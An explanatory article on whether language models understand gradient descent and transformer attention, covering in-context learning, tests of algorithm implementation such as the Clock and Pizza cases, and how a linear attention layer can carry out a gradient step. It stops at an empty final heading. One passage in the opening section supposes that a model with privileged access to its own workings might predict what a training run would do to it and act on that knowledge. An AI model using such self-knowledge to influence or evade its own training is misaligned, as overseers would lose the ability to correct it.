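# Do neural networks understand algorithms like the ones that trained or run them?

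## Gradient descent, attention and learning from examples in a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Nearly all of today's models depend on two algorithms. Gradient descent produced the numbers inside them through a very long series of small corrections. The transformer, a network design from 2017, uses those numbers to turn a user's text into an answer. Researchers have wondered whether networks trained and run this way are especially good with these two algorithms. Understanding that question requires knowing what each algorithm does and, most importantly, which of them a finished model runs.

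### Gradient descent

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. To improve the weights, the training software needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in the text. The loss at a position is about 0.1 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01.

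The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Taken together, these numbers point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the software moves the weights the opposite way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the set of all the weights, L(w) is the loss, ∇L(w) is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the step length.

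A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose it predicts y as w times x, the weight starts at 1, and the only training example is x = 2, y = 6. The prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 8 and the gradient is the error times the input, −4 × 2 = −8. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 2.88. Another step moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 1.04, and further steps bring the weight closer to the correct value of 3. A learning rate of 0.6 would have moved the weight to 5.8 on the first step and increased the loss, which is why the steps have to be small.

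With many weights and N examples the arithmetic is the same. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write it for a linear model that predicts y as a matrix W times a vector x:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Each example contributes its own error multiplied by its own input, and the change in the weights, ΔW, is a sum of these contributions.

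In practice, the software computes each gradient on a batch of text, because going through the whole dataset for every step would take far too long. It also usually uses a refinement such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. The first transformers learned to translate this way, over 100,000 steps of Adam with roughly 25,000 tokens of each language in a batch.

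### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and activations are the intermediate numbers it produces along the way. The network computes them anew from each prompt, using the same weights every time.

A transformer begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). The layers come next, 96 of them in GPT-3's case. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original design sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds something to it. If h is the vector on arrival at a layer, then, in the description that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),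 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, which leaves out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

So at any depth, the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers communicate, since a late layer can use what a much earlier one added.

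After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Software outside the network picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A long answer therefore takes many forward passes, roughly one per token.

### Attention

Attention is the only part of the forward pass that moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the first transformer around it, and that paper's version of attention is still standard. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each a shorter vector. The match between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Training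 can arrange the matrices so that, for instance, the query at a pronoun matches the keys at nouns it might refer to.

The network then turns the match scores into proportions and uses them to average the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

In a language model, the sums run only over position i and the positions before it. The operation on the right, the softmax, makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the proportions add up to one. If two positions have scaled scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them proportions of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output consists mostly of the first one's value. d is the number of entries in each key vector. The network divides by the square root of d whenever it runs, but Vaswani and colleagues added this step to help training, because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region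 where gradients are tiny.

A layer carries out several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer, and GPT-3 has 96.

Linear attention is the same thing without the softmax. The scores multiply the values directly, and the sum can then be regrouped:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ

The matrix in brackets does not depend on the query, so a network can build it up token by token instead of going back over the whole text for each new position. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) used this to make the computation needed to generate text grow only in proportion to the text's length, with a variant that first passes queries and keys through a fixed function. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models now mix softmax attention with a descendant of linear attention, as *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026)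 notes. The bracketed matrix is a sum of products of vectors, one product per position, much as ΔW is a sum of products, one per example. This similarity allows an attention layer to reproduce a step of gradient descent.

### Which algorithm does a finished model run?

Software outside the network controls training. For each batch, the software runs a forward pass, keeps the activations and computes the loss. It then runs a backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input to find how the loss depends on each activation and, from that, on each weight. The result is the gradient, which the software uses to update the weights.

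Running a finished model involves only the forward pass. There is no loss, because nobody knows the "right" next token of an answer that does not exist yet, and there is no backward pass or weight update. A deployed model therefore executes the transformer's computation every time someone uses it, but it does not execute gradient descent, which shaped it during training.

During training, the network ran only the forward pass, as it does in use. The training software then computed the gradient and changed the weights slightly, and the next forward pass had no record of the old weights. So if a language model is good at gradient descent, the skill cannot come from having performed the algorithm that trained it. It might come from the many machine learning textbooks and papers in its training text, or from a procedure resembling gradient descent that developed within the forward pass because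 it improved predictions.

The weights of most models that people use stay fixed after release, so praise or correction in a chat does not change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, makes this point about frontier models in general. But there are a growing number of exceptions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on models that keep learning long assumed a separate training stage, and how test-time training, which updates some weights while the model is in use, drops that assumption. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on the method. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, certain feed-forward blocks contain a small matrix that changes by gradient steps as the model takes in its input.

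A model of this kind carries out a form of gradient descent when it runs because engineers wrote the update rule into its design. An ordinary transformer has no such rule and its weights stay fixed when it runs, so it would have to learn to do something equivalent through training alone.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 4 →", a capable model continues with 9, having found from the three examples that the rule is to double the number and add one. Brown and colleagues named this in-context learning. Because the weights stay fixed, any adaptation must take place in the activations.

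GPT-3 made the phenomenon famous. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognizes one from its training. This is hard to settle for the doubling prompt, because sequences with that rule must occur in many school exercises, and the three examples may only indicate which familiar exercise the user has in mind.

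The other way to teach a model from the same examples is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The software would treat "3 → 7" and the rest as training text, compute the loss on the numbers after the arrows, and take gradient steps until the model predicted them well. The model might then complete "4 →" with 9 without any examples in the prompt, and it would still do so next week. With in-context learning, the model doesn't keep what it learned from the examples when a new conversation starts without them. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

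Fine-tuning a model on examples and putting the same examples in its prompt produce different results. Ghosh and colleagues invented artificial languages, sets of strings that obey a formal grammar, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They gave 18 open models the same example strings by both methods, then tested whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with small errors. Fine-tuning generally did better when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, but the two methods did equally well on strings from a different language. The two methods produced similar probabilities while models had only partly learned the language by either method, and the probabilities diverged as the models improved.

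Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a gap in the other direction. Their training sentences included descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, while for others it came first in some sentences and second in others. The model then had to choose the right name for a description of a celebrity whose name had always come first. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to 100% with the sentences in its prompt. After plain fine-tuning on the same sentences it scored close to zero, because it chose the names of other celebrities, which it had seen after a description during training. Fine-tuning did considerably better on reversed facts that belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge, and better still when the training data also included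 inferences that a model had drawn in context.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning works better depends on the task. Because their results differ, it is hard to believe that a prompt simply has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole network on the prompt's contents. The forward pass could still perform gradient descent on something smaller, such as a simple inner model that the transformer fits to the examples and then discards.

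### The question

Are language models better at carrying out, predicting or explaining gradient descent and transformer computation than other algorithms of similar difficulty, or better than other systems are at these two? The answer depends largely on what counts as understanding an algorithm, but the question matters in practice for explaining in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that in-context learning is an implicit kind of fine-tuning, and von Oswald and colleagues proposed that it is gradient descent inside the forward pass. Other researchers have explained it as Bayesian inference, among other things, so the answer also depends heavily on which algorithm the model actually runs. The question matters for interpretability too, because researchers increasingly use language models to interpret networks. Barez and colleagues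 describe the hypothesis that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can reach facts about its own computation that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour. If so, a model may be the best available interpreter of its own activations. Privileged access would also matter for safety, because a model that had accurate information about its own workings, and could predict what a training run would do to it, might be able to act on that information.

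## What would count as understanding, and why resemblance might help

"Understanding an algorithm" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. A system emulates an algorithm if it produces the algorithm's results by carrying out the same steps or equivalent ones. It predicts an algorithm if it can correctly state how a run will turn out, using any method. It explains a computation if it can correctly state which parts or steps produced the result.

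People often have all three abilities, but none of them guarantees another. A falling stone follows Newton's laws without being able to state them or predict where it will land. A student can recite the procedure for long division and then get a division wrong. In the one-weight example above, where the weight times 2 should equal 6, someone can predict where gradient descent will end up by dividing 6 by 2, without taking any gradient steps or ever having heard of gradients.

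### Models that know the rule and misapply it

Language models can also define a concept correctly but fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, about 28% of the answers were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

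Those models are now old, but a more recent test suggests the problem remains. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion weights. The task required no recall because the prompt contained the whole procedure, a list of simple arithmetic steps such as "add the last two results". Average accuracy was 63% for procedures of 5 steps and 20% for procedures of 95 steps. Many failures were missing answers or runs that stopped early, so bad arithmetic may not be the main cause. One step of gradient descent for a single weight and ten examples takes about 40 arithmetic operations, so a model that writes out its work could know the formula and still get the new weight wrong.

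Stronger models do better, though unevenly. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, the gap on one simple kind of set was 26 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.8, and both models kept a large gap on code. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a case study in Minecraft, found that frontier models are rapidly getting better at applying what they know. So language models can do more than recite, but a correct explanation of gradient descent is weak evidence that a model can run it, and researchers have to test explaining and running separately.

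A model can also predict accurately without the knowledge that would explain its predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. Once fine-tuned to output the force on a planet, it gave answers that implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), such a model did not represent gravitational forces internally even after training on 20 billion tokens.

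### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Whether a network emulates an algorithm depends on what happens between its input and its output. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that turns 1 into 4, 2 into 6, 3 into 8 and 4 into 10. The network might double the input and then add 2 (2x + 2), or it might add 1 and then double the result (2(x + 1)). Both procedures give the same output for every number, so testing inputs and outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

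The usual approach is to look inside the network for parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 10, 20 and 30 and save that group's activations, then run it on 1, 2 and 3 with the saved activations copied in. If they are right, the output changes from 6 to 33, because the network now adds 3 to 30. If the group actually holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output is 51. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. In one definition that *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out, a network and an algorithm are equivalent if swaps of this kind give the same output in both, for every pair of inputs.

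This swap test can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). Each algorithm has only one intermediate value, and that value determines x. If researchers copy it from a run on 10 into a run on 3, the output is 22 under either algorithm. Reading the neurons doesn't help either, since a reader who finds x + 1 can double it and subtract 2 to get 2x.

A more general problem with the swap test is that researchers have to decide how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, any network matches any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions (one is that the activations still distinguish different inputs). They also showed this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary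 went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. With a sufficiently flexible translation, these models matched an algorithm for the task perfectly on the swap test, so the match came from the translation and not from anything the models had learned.

Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but a linear translation can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can pass causal tests of this kind on the same network. A claim that a transformer implements gradient descent therefore needs a simple translation, swaps that have the predicted effects, and some reason to prefer gradient descent to other algorithms that would fit.

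### Learning speed as a test

Morrison proposes looking at how quickly a network learns a new task. Suppose one network doubles and then adds 2, while another adds 1 and then doubles, so both compute 2x + 2. The first needs only a new multiplier to compute 4x + 2, but two changes to compute 4x + 4. The second needs only a new multiplier to compute 4x + 4, which is 4(x + 1), but two changes to compute 4x + 2, which is 4(x + ½). Each network should learn faster when it needs only one change, so the task it learns faster should identify its algorithm.

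Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks that had all learned 2x + 2 from different random starting weights. They fine-tuned each network on six pairs of new tasks like the pair above, and assigned it an algorithm if at least five of the pairs agreed. They classed 54 networks as using 2(x + 1), 13 as using 2x + 2, and 33 as neither. Random results would have led the method to assign an algorithm to about 22 networks instead of 67, so it was detecting a real difference between the networks. That difference was hard to find by comparing their accuracy, activations or weights.

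It is less clear whether that difference is a difference in algorithm. The researchers also built a tiny network by hand, with parts that plainly double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, the speed test gave the expected answer, 2x + 2. When they changed the learning rule so that it also pulled the weights towards each other, the test result for the same network was 2(x + 1). Morrison accepts this and holds that a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning rule. This is hard to accept if the question is what a finished model does in a forward pass, because the forward pass would be the same under both learning rules. The test also requires further training, which Morrison and colleagues concede may be impractical for the largest language models.

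### Clock and Pizza

The best-known case of two algorithms that give the same answers comes from modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In most of the networks they analysed, training had placed the numbers around a circle. The researchers described two ways such a network could use those positions to compute the answer.

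With the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. A network has to do this with coordinates, using the formula for the cosine of a sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and attention makes that kind of multiplication possible.

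With the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoints for 10 and 3, for 11 and 2, and for 4 and 9 all lie on one line through the centre of the clock, and all these pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, without multiplying anything. The region around each line looks like a pair of pizza slices. But 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, and so do 2 and 8, so a single circle can't distinguish these pairs even though their answers are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. With only one circle, a Pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

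The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both formulas give the correct answer the highest score, except where the extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero. That factor shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two networks that added correctly. The scores depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in a network with constant attention weights, but only slightly in a network with ordinary attention. For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the Clock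 and the other used the Pizza.

Later work disputes the claim about the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and re-examined the ones Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. They argue that both designs learn the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This is strong evidence about small networks that do nothing except modular addition. It does not directly contradict *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models do ordinary addition with a version of the Clock.

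Both sides could also be partly right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two low-level versions of one more abstract algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders after several divisions. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. On this view, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail one includes, as does whether two programs do the same search when one stores its data in a list and the other in a queue.

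The question is still meaningful, as an experiment with known answers shows. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six different procedures directly into transformers for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 variants of each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the activations. Their measure distinguished all six procedures. It also reflected the broader difference between sorting and counting, giving the sorting procedures an average similarity of 0.43 to each other and only 0.01 to the counting ones. "Gradient descent" could likewise mean an exact update formula or a family of methods that reduce an error step by step, and evidence that a network has learned some method in the family does not show that it has learned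 that formula.

### The argument from resemblance

Why might a network be better at algorithms like its own? Someone who wants to know how a friend will take bad news can imagine receiving it and see what they feel. This works because the two people are alike, and it requires no theory of emotions. The corresponding argument for neural networks has three premises:

1. The network contains machinery that performs operations of this kind.
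2. The network can apply that machinery to an instance of the algorithm that a prompt describes.
3. The network can report the result or use it in further work.

All three are open to doubt, but if they hold, the network should do better on algorithms that resemble its own than on comparable ones that do not.

The machinery is clearly there for attention. Whether it is there for gradient descent is an open question, because that depends on von Oswald and colleagues being right that something like gradient descent developed within the forward pass. Their proposal faces the problem of 2x + 2, because a transformer whose answers match those of gradient descent may be getting them in another way.

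The claim that the network can apply its machinery to a described case is, I think, the weakest of the three for attention.

A word processor runs on a chip that performs billions of additions a second, but this does not enable it to add up a column of figures in a document. Similarly, an attention head works only on the model's own activations. Suppose a prompt asks for the match scores between the query (1, 2) and the keys (3, 0) and (0, 2), which are 3 and 4. To compute them directly with a head, the network would have to turn the written numbers into that head's actual query and keys. It could more easily use whatever machinery it uses for other arithmetic, and then its resemblance to the algorithm would not help.

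Networks do reuse some of their machinery, though. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and introduces it with the problem of finding the month six months after August. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the representation of numbers used for addition also plays a causal role in subtraction, and some role in multiplication and division. In both cases, training produced the machinery because it helped the network process the contents of prompts. If a procedure like gradient descent developed in the forward pass for the same reason, a network might be able to reuse it too. Gradient descent therefore has a better chance of satisfying the premise than attention does, even though the network certainly performs attention.

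A computation can take place in a model's activations without affecting what the model says about it. In Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals, and even worked through 9.90 and 9.11 as an illustration, but answered that 9.11 was larger when asked directly. Zhang argues that models learn to explain a procedure and to execute it along separate, unconnected pathways. His claim that this is a built-in limit of today's designs fits poorly with the progress since then, but the disconnection also appears in newer tests. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognized characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. Interventions closed part of the gap, which suggests that the model had some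 ability it was not using.

The argument is also stronger for some abilities than for others. A network that could run its own machinery on a described case could emulate the algorithm and use the result as its prediction. To explain the algorithm, the network would also need information about the steps. People who recognize a face instantly, for example, can rarely say how they did it.

### What models have read

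A language model might be good at questions about gradient descent and transformers for a simpler reason, which is that its training text includes many textbooks, research papers, lecture notes, code and worked examples on both. A model could learn from these that a high learning rate makes training unstable, just as it learns facts about volcanoes, without any part of it resembling what it learns about.

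This explanation and the argument from resemblance predict many of the same successes, but they differ most in unfamiliar cases. Reading should help most with definitions, standard results and well-known examples. Machinery that runs the algorithm should also work on new numbers and in settings that no textbook discusses. However, success in new cases alone can't show which explanation is right, because a model can also learn a general method from books and apply it to new numbers.

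### Two controls

Separating the explanations takes two comparisons. The first is with a matched algorithm that does not resemble the model's own. It should have about as many steps, use numbers of similar size, take about as long to describe and be covered about as well in the training text. For attention, one candidate is convolution, which also computes weighted sums over positions but fixes each weight by distance instead of computing it from match scores. For gradient descent on a single weight, the matched algorithm could be bisection, which finds the best value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

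A perfect match is impossible, and coverage in the training text is especially hard to equalize. This is why the other comparison is needed, with a different kind of system that has learned from the same data. For attention, that could be a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. If books explain a transformer's skill with attention, a recurrent network that has read the same books should show the same advantage. The quantity of interest is then a difference between differences:

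(transformer on attention − transformer on convolution) − (recurrent network on attention − recurrent network on convolution)

Suppose the transformer scores 80% on attention and 70% on convolution. If the recurrent network scores 75% and 65%, both have the same 10-point gap, so the result is zero and the questions about attention were easier or better documented. If the recurrent network scores 65% on both, the transformer has an extra 10-point advantage on attention that the text does not explain. Tests of privileged access use the same idea when they give a second model the same data about the first model's behaviour.

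However, networks with different designs can still learn similar procedures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network without attention learned nearly the same solution to modular addition as the transformers did. Researchers would have to look inside the control system too, in case it had learned the procedure it was supposed to lack. This is the main difficulty for gradient descent, because it trains nearly all neural networks. The two systems have to differ in the forward pass, where one must use a procedure like gradient descent and the other must not.

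## How attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make a single linear attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent during an ordinary forward pass. Given a prompt with examples of a linear relationship, the layer outputs the prediction a linear model would make after one step of gradient descent on those examples.

### Changing the data instead of the weights

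The prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, followed by a query, which is an input without a target. The inner model predicts y as Wx, and a gradient step changes W by ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ, as before.

An attention layer can only add something to the vectors that pass through it, and here those vectors hold the examples. The derivation therefore has to turn the change in the weights into a change in the data. After the step, the loss is

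L(W + ΔW) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖(W + ΔW) xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

= (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔW xᵢ)‖²

The second line moves ΔW xᵢ from the prediction to the target. W now stays fixed, and the change that the update would have made to each prediction is subtracted from its target. The errors are the same either way, and the gradient depends only on the inputs and the errors, so a second step computed from the new targets also equals an ordinary second step.

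### The four matrices

Von Oswald and colleagues put each example's input and target into a single vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), so a token here is a data point and not a piece of text. Besides its query, key and value matrices, the layer has a projection matrix P that multiplies its output before the network adds it to the token. With W₀ for the inner model's starting weights, I for the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged) and a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

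W_Q = W_K = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ]

W_V = [ 0 0 ; W₀ −I ]

P = (η/N) I

The query and key matrices keep the input and erase the target, so the match score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix computes W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, which is the starting model's error on an example. P supplies the learning rate. Linear attention then changes token j as follows:

(xⱼ, yⱼ) ← (xⱼ, yⱼ) + (η/N) Σᵢ (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) (xᵢ · xⱼ)

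= (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ)

This is the change to the data derived above, and the layer makes it for every example at once.

The query has no target, so its token starts with the negative of the starting model's prediction, −W₀x, in the target's place. The layer subtracts ΔW x from this value, as it does from each example's target. Flipping the sign then gives (W₀ + ΔW)x, the updated model's prediction. The layer leaves the query token out of the keys and values because the query is not an example to learn from.

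### A worked example

Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. The inner model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

In ordinary gradient descent, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its input and averaging gives a gradient of (−2 − 8)/2 = −5, so the weight rises to 0.5 and the prediction for 3 is 1.5.

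In the attention layer, the query matches the two keys with scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The values are −2 and −4, and P multiplies by 0.1/2 = 0.05. The layer therefore adds 0.05 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −1.5 to the query token, and flipping the sign gives 1.5. Meanwhile the two examples attend to each other and to themselves, which lowers their targets to 1.5 and 3. A second layer with the same matrices works on these new targets:

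| | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 2) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.125) |
| Second example | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 2.25) |
| Query token | (3, 0) | (3, −1.5) | (3, −2.625) |
| Weight under gradient descent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Prediction for 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.625 |

Each further layer removes a quarter of the remaining error, so ten layers would predict about 5.66. A learning rate of 0.4 would have reached 6 in one step, but only for these two examples. The rate is part of the layer's weights, so it has to be a compromise across all the prompts the layer might receive.

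With a starting weight of 0, the first layer only adds up the targets, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. One could describe this without mentioning gradients, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer amounts to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts from similar examples. The second layer is better evidence for gradient descent because it works with the errors that remain after the first.

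The network also doesn't have to compute the weight of 0.5. If it computes match scores first, it gets from the examples to 1.5 without that weight. If it regroups the sum, as linear attention allows, it first builds a matrix whose only nonzero entry is −10. Multiplying that entry by 0.05 gives −0.5, which is the learned weight with its sign flipped. The two orders are algebraically equivalent, so both emulate the gradient step.

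### Fast weights

The idea that a network can compute weights while it runs is much older than the transformer. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed systems of two networks, in which a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights continually changes the "fast" weights of another as input arrives. One of his update rules adds an outer product, the matrix obtained by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the matrix that linear attention builds up token by token follows this rule, apart from a normalization step in some versions:

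W ← W + v kᵀ

The matrix W is an activation in the usual description of a transformer and a weight matrix in Schmidhuber's. In-context learning leaves the trained weights fixed, but whether it leaves all "the weights" unchanged depends partly on whether W is counted among them.

The additive rule has a limited memory. If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be at right angles to one another, and once there are more, looking up one key brings back a mixture of several values. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced it with the delta rule from 1960, which first checks what the memory already returns for a key and writes only the difference:

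W ← W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

β is a learning rate that the network computes for each token. In the worked example, with β fixed at 0.05, the first example raises the weight to 0.1. The memory now returns 0.2 for the second example instead of 4, so the rule adds 0.05 × 3.8 × 2 = 0.38. The weight ends at 0.48, where the additive rule reaches 0.5.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) lists the loss that each such rule reduces. The delta rule is a gradient step on half the squared difference between v and W k. The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss −vᵀW k, which can fall without limit as W grows. In this loose sense, every linear attention layer performs gradient descent, even an untrained one. Von Oswald and colleagues make the stronger claim that the layer can reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt. Whether it does depends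 on what training puts into the keys and values.

### What training finds

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on random regression problems. Each problem had a new random linear rule and ten examples that followed it without noise, each with ten numbers as input and one as output. Training reduced the error on the query and never repeated a problem.

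They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent starting from weights of zero, using the learning rate that did best over 10,000 problems. The two had the same loss and almost the same predictions. The layer's output is linear in the query, so its derivative gives the ten weights of the model it implicitly uses, and these closely matched the weights from gradient descent. When the inputs were larger than in training, both methods got worse in the same way, whereas a method that solved the regression exactly would not have got worse, because the data had no noise.

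The trained matrices also matched the constructed ones. After a simple rescaling, von Oswald and colleagues could average the two sets, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. The simplicity of the rescaling matters because a flexible enough translation can make any network match any algorithm. For a single linear layer on this task, the evidence that training finds the gradient step is about as strong as such evidence can be.

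Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The reason seems to be that each layer changed the inputs as well as the targets:

x ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) x

X contains the example inputs as columns, and γ is a small number learned in training. Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this addition GD++. The addition helps because the loss is usually steep in some directions and shallow in others, and a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the shallow ones. The transformation turns a steepness of λ into λ(1 − γλ)². Across problems with 25 examples, they measured steepnesses from 0.097 to 7.7, and the trained network had a γ of about 0.099. By their formula, the transformation narrows this range to about 0.095 to 1.5, so one learning rate suits all directions better.

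A two-layer network that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly in both its weights and its predictions. The result for a network with five separate layers is weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, to match that network's predictions. Averaging the weights worked only for some training runs.

### When one step is the best a layer can do

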